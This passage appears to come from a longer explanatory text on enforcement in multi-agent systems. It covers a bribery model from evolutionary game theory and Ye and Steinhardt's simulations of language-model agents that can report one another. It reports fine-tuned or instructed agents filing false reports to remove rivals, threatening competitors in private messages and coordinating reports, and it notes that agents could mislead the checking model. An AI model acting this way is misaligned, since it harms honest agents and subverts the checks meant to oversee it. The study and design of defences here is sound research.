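An offender can also pay the enforcer to look away. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*, added bribes to a public goods game with pooled punishment. A defector offers each punisher a bribe with probability *q*, and the punisher accepts with probability *p*. If the bribe goes through, the defector pays *h* instead of the fine, *B*. Its expected loss to each punisher is therefore

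(1 − *pq*) × *B* + *pq* × *h*.

In the four-agent game introduced earlier, an agent gains 12 credits by contributing nothing. Suppose the other three agents are punishers, each punisher's fine is 5 credits, and each bribe is 2 credits. Without bribery, the free-rider loses 15 credits and would do better to contribute. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5, it loses 12.75 credits, still enough to deter it. If both are 0.8, it loses only about 9.2 credits, and free-riding becomes profitable.

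Bribes also change the punishers' incomes. Each punisher pays a fee, *G*, into the punishment fund, so without bribes it always earns *G* less than a cooperator that doesn't pay. Each bribe brings a punisher *b* credits. In a large population where agents meet in random groups of *N*, punishers and plain cooperators earn the same when the share of defectors is

*G* / (*pq* × (*N* − 1) × *b*).

This share is about 26% when the fee is 1 credit, the bribe is 2 credits, and *p* and *q* are both 0.8. Bribes therefore offset the cost of being an enforcer only while there are enough offenders to pay them, so an enforcer that depends on this income has no incentive to end violations.

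Liu, Chen and Szolnoki found that cooperation could survive either in a stable mixture of cooperators, defectors and punishers or in an endless cycle among them. In the cycle, defectors displace cooperators, punishers enriched by bribes displace defectors, and cooperators that avoid the fee displace punishers. The stable mixture requires *pq* × *b* to exceed a defector's expected loss to each punisher. That is possible only if a bribe is worth more to the punisher than it costs the defector, so with ordinary payments cooperation can survive only through the cycle.

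Giving enforcers more power may not help when they can be bribed. According to Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues found that when bribery was possible, giving leaders more power reduced contributions. In the mathematical model from *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022), when defectors were more willing than cooperators to bribe, stronger leaders helped cooperation in poor economic conditions but harmed it in rich ones.

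### False reports by language-model agents

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, an agent had no need to bribe an enforcer, because every agent could act as one. Any agent could report any other for breaking a norm, with a written reason, and the platform could then remove the target for the rest of the run. Ye and Steinhardt used three environments:

- **Social media.** Each of 16, 32 or 64 agents writes posts to promote a product. In every round, 64 simulated users each vote for a favourite post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes.
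- **Chatbots.** The same numbers of agents are paired at random, and both members of a pair answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner earns 1 point.
- **Fishery.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can catch up to 100 fish a round, and the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 remain.

Runs lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting eight times. Half the agents were good and half were bad. In one set of runs, the bad agents were models fine-tuned (trained further) on bad advice and insecure code. The good agents had the same amount of extra training, but on good advice and secure code. In three other sets, the bad agents differed from the good ones only in their instructions. These told them to win at all costs in one set, hinted that they could use the reporting system to eliminate competitors in another,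 and told them outright to do so in the third.

Ye and Steinhardt first tried removing any agent that anyone reported. In the social media and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents made false reports far more often than the good agents did, so the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nothing in the training data had concerned reporting. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was reporting a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Some bad agents also sent private messages threatening to report a competitor or asking others to report it.

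Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern with a second base model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the social media environment, bad agents also made more false reports after training on 20,000 examples than on 10,000, while good agents made more accurate ones.

The evidence from the chatbots is harder to interpret than the evidence from social media. Chatbot agents rarely filed reports in early tests, so the researchers added a line telling them to think about improving their place on the leaderboard and about whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Mentioning the two together may have suggested to the agents that they could use reports to climb the leaderboard. But the good agents received the same line and made fewer false reports, so the line cannot explain the whole difference.

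Some "false" reports may also have been true, because the automatic judge that classified them tended to miss violations. It cleared 389 of the 887 chatbot agents in one sample, but a more expensive judge found violations by 110 of those 389.

### Why the fishery was different

In the fishery, the same kind of fine-tuned agents made mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to strategic behavior. On social media, every competitor takes votes, so an agent benefits from removing a competitor whether or not that competitor follows the rules. In the fishery, an agent that overfishes leaves fewer fish for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting the real offenders.

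Another possible explanation is that violations were easier to see in the fishery, where every agent could see how much the others had caught. Social media agents saw only the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts, and chatbot agents saw only their last opponent's answer. An agent with less information will accuse more innocent agents by mistake. Good agents were more accurate with equally limited information, which supports Ye and Steinhardt's explanation, but the two explanations could both be partly right. Hiding the catches in the fishery would help to distinguish them.

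The fishery was also open to abuse. Bad agents instructed to win at all costs made false reports there far more often than the fine-tuned agents did. With automatic removal, so many agents were gone within three rounds that the fishery could not continue. The bad agents lost out too, because no agent earns anything from a collapsed run. An owner therefore cannot rely on agents' self-interest to keep reports honest, even where accurate reports would benefit them.

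### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules for deciding what happens after a report.

1. **Remove on any report.** The platform removes the target without checking anything.
2. **Check first.** A small language model reads the target's recent actions and the reporter's reason. The platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. Each report requires a check, and an agent whose report fails can simply make another.
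3. **Remove false reporters.** The platform checks the report, and if it fails, removes the reporter instead of the target. This stops agents from flooding the system with false reports, but an honest agent can lose its place over one mistake.
4. **Weight reports by reputation.** The platform keeps a score for each agent's reliability and ignores reports until the combined scores of those accusing a target are high enough to justify a check.
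5. **Escalate the penalty for false reports.** This works like the fourth rule, except that each additional false report takes more valid reports to make up for than the one before.

Under the fourth rule, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has the reputation

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

Each time an agent reports a target, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score. It runs a check when the score reaches 2/3. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, so it can trigger a check alone. After the check, the platform updates the reputation of every agent that contributed to the score and resets it to zero.

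The fifth rule replaces *f* with a penalty that grows faster:

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

Ye and Steinhardt set *k* to 3, so the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

Suppose an agent has made one valid report and two false ones. Under the fourth rule, its reputation is 3/6, or 0.5, and two such agents have to report the same target before the platform runs a check. Under the fifth rule, its reputation is 3/13, or about 0.23, and three such agents have to report the target. To trigger a check alone again, the agent has to bring its reputation back to 2/3, which takes four valid reports in total under the fourth rule and 18 under the fifth.

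This difference matters when agents make honest reports to offset dishonest ones. Under the fourth rule, an agent can make one false report for every two valid ones and never fall below 2/3. If every false report counts three times, without escalation, the limit drops to one false report for every six valid ones. With escalation, an agent that keeps to any fixed ratio eventually falls below 2/3. In a total of 300 reports, an agent that made its valid reports first could include 100 false ones under the fourth rule, 42 under the fixed multiplier and 9 under escalation without losing the power to trigger a check.

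Escalation has a drawback that would not show up in a run of 15 rounds. Ye and Steinhardt prove that reputation falls towards zero for any agent that makes false reports at a steady rate, however low, including an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes. If 5% of its reports fail the check, its reputation is about 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. A platform that ran for months would gradually come to disregard reports from its most active honest enforcers. It could avoid this by letting old mistakes expire, but an agent that knew the expiry date could wait until then before lying again.

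### How the five rules performed

The three environments and four kinds of bad agent give 12 settings. The table shows Ye and Steinhardt's score for how well each rule separated violators from compliant agents. As before, a score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

| Rule | Social media, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Lowest of all 12 | Highest of all 12 |
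|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Weight by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Escalate the penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Checking reports helped in nearly every setting, even though the model doing the checking was tiny by current standards, with 0.6 billion parameters.

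Removing false reporters worked best in all three environments when the bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse the system, because agents that file many false reports are soon removed. With fine-tuned chatbots, it produced the worst result, a score of 0.72, which is worse than chance and worse than removing every reported agent. Ye and Steinhardt point out that the rule removes good agents whenever they make a mistake or the checking model wrongly rejects their report. The rule is much narrower than the institutional penalties on all punishers that nearly eliminated cooperation in Nguyen and colleagues' model, but it can still discourage or remove the agents that enforce the norm.

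Escalation ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. In the twelfth, social media with agents told to win at all costs, it came third by a negligible margin. Another rule had the highest single score, but escalation's lowest was 1.77, well above chance. Escalation never removes an agent for making a false report, so an honest mistake only reduces that agent's influence. In the setting where it came third, escalation had removed about as many violators by the end as the rule against false reporters, but only about half as many compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt recommend escalation to designers who don't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

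Escalation also required less checking than the second rule in eight of the 12 settings, because the platform ignored many reports from unreliable agents. But it required 71% more checking when social media agents had explicit instructions to abuse the system.

The exact rankings are less reliable than the broad pattern. Ye and Steinhardt varied *k* in a smaller test with four runs per setting. For chatbots told to win at all costs, the score was 4.43 when *k* was 1, 3.13 when it was 3, 6.61 when it was 5 and 3.64 when it was 7. They attribute such swings to chance. A gap of a few tenths between two rules in the main results therefore means little, but the collapse of simple rules in several settings is harder to dismiss as chance.

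The score also measures how well a rule chooses its targets, not how many offenders it stops. Escalation removed violators more slowly than some other rules in several settings. If one bad agent could do serious damage in a single round, an owner might prefer a faster rule and accept more wrongful removals.

### Making every agent an enforcer

Allowing every agent to report may be an easy way to add a very large number of enforcers, but if half the agents are bad, half the new enforcers will be bad too. If the platform acts on any single report, one dishonest agent is enough to get an honest agent sanctioned.

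Even honest enforcers create this problem when there are many of them. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of reporting an offender and a 1% chance of reporting a compliant agent by mistake, and that they decide independently. The table compares removing an agent after any report with removing it only after at least three.

| Enforcers | Reports needed | Offenders removed | Compliant agents removed |
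|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 1 | 99% | 39% |
| 50 | 3 | 89% | 1% |

Under the one-report rule, 50 enforcers remove about 50% more offenders than 10 do, but four times as many compliant agents. Under the three-report rule, 50 enforcers remove more offenders and fewer compliant agents than 10 do under the one-report rule. The larger team helps here because the owner can require more evidence. However, this protection depends on the reports being independent. Three bad agents that agree on a target can meet the requirement at any time, which is a reason to check the reports as well as count them.

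Ye and Steinhardt found that bad agents' rate of false reporting stayed roughly flat as the population grew from 16 to 64 on social media and with the chatbots, and from 4 to 20 in the fishery. They suggest that false reports may be worth making however many competitors there are, or that current models are not sophisticated enough to adjust. If each agent files the same number of reports whatever the population size, quadrupling the population quadruples both the false reports and the possible targets. Each good agent's risk stays about the same, but the platform has four times as many reports to check.

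Good and bad agents increased together, and all of them could report, so this result does not show what happens when an owner adds enforcers to a fixed group of offenders. A more direct test would keep the number of bad agents at eight and vary how many good agents can report, both with and without letting the bad agents report.

The owner can also change who reports on whom. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds, which would make it harder to target a particular rival. They also suggest considering whether the reporting agent competes with the accused when weighing a report. In the warehouse, a complaint from an agent that would inherit the accused agent's shelves deserves more scrutiny than one from an agent with nothing to gain.

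All of these designs depend on the checker. In the simulations, the checking model reads the reporter's reason, so an agent could write a reason that misleads it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test attacks on the checking model. The main scores also rely on a language model to decide who was guilty, so a violation that both models miss would not count against the offender or the rule.

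The simulations also treat agents as fixed types. An agent that breaks a norm once and then obeys it for the rest of the run still counts as a violator, and removing it counts as a success. The scores therefore cannot show whether agents behaved better after seeing others removed, even though every agent received a list of those banned in the previous round.

Removal was the only sanction, so the platform could not repair a compromised agent or restore one that it had removed by mistake. As milder alternatives, Ye and Steinhardt propose temporary suspension or limits on how often an agent can act. These would make a false report less damaging to its victim and less valuable to the competitor that made it, but they would also weaken the penalty for real violations.
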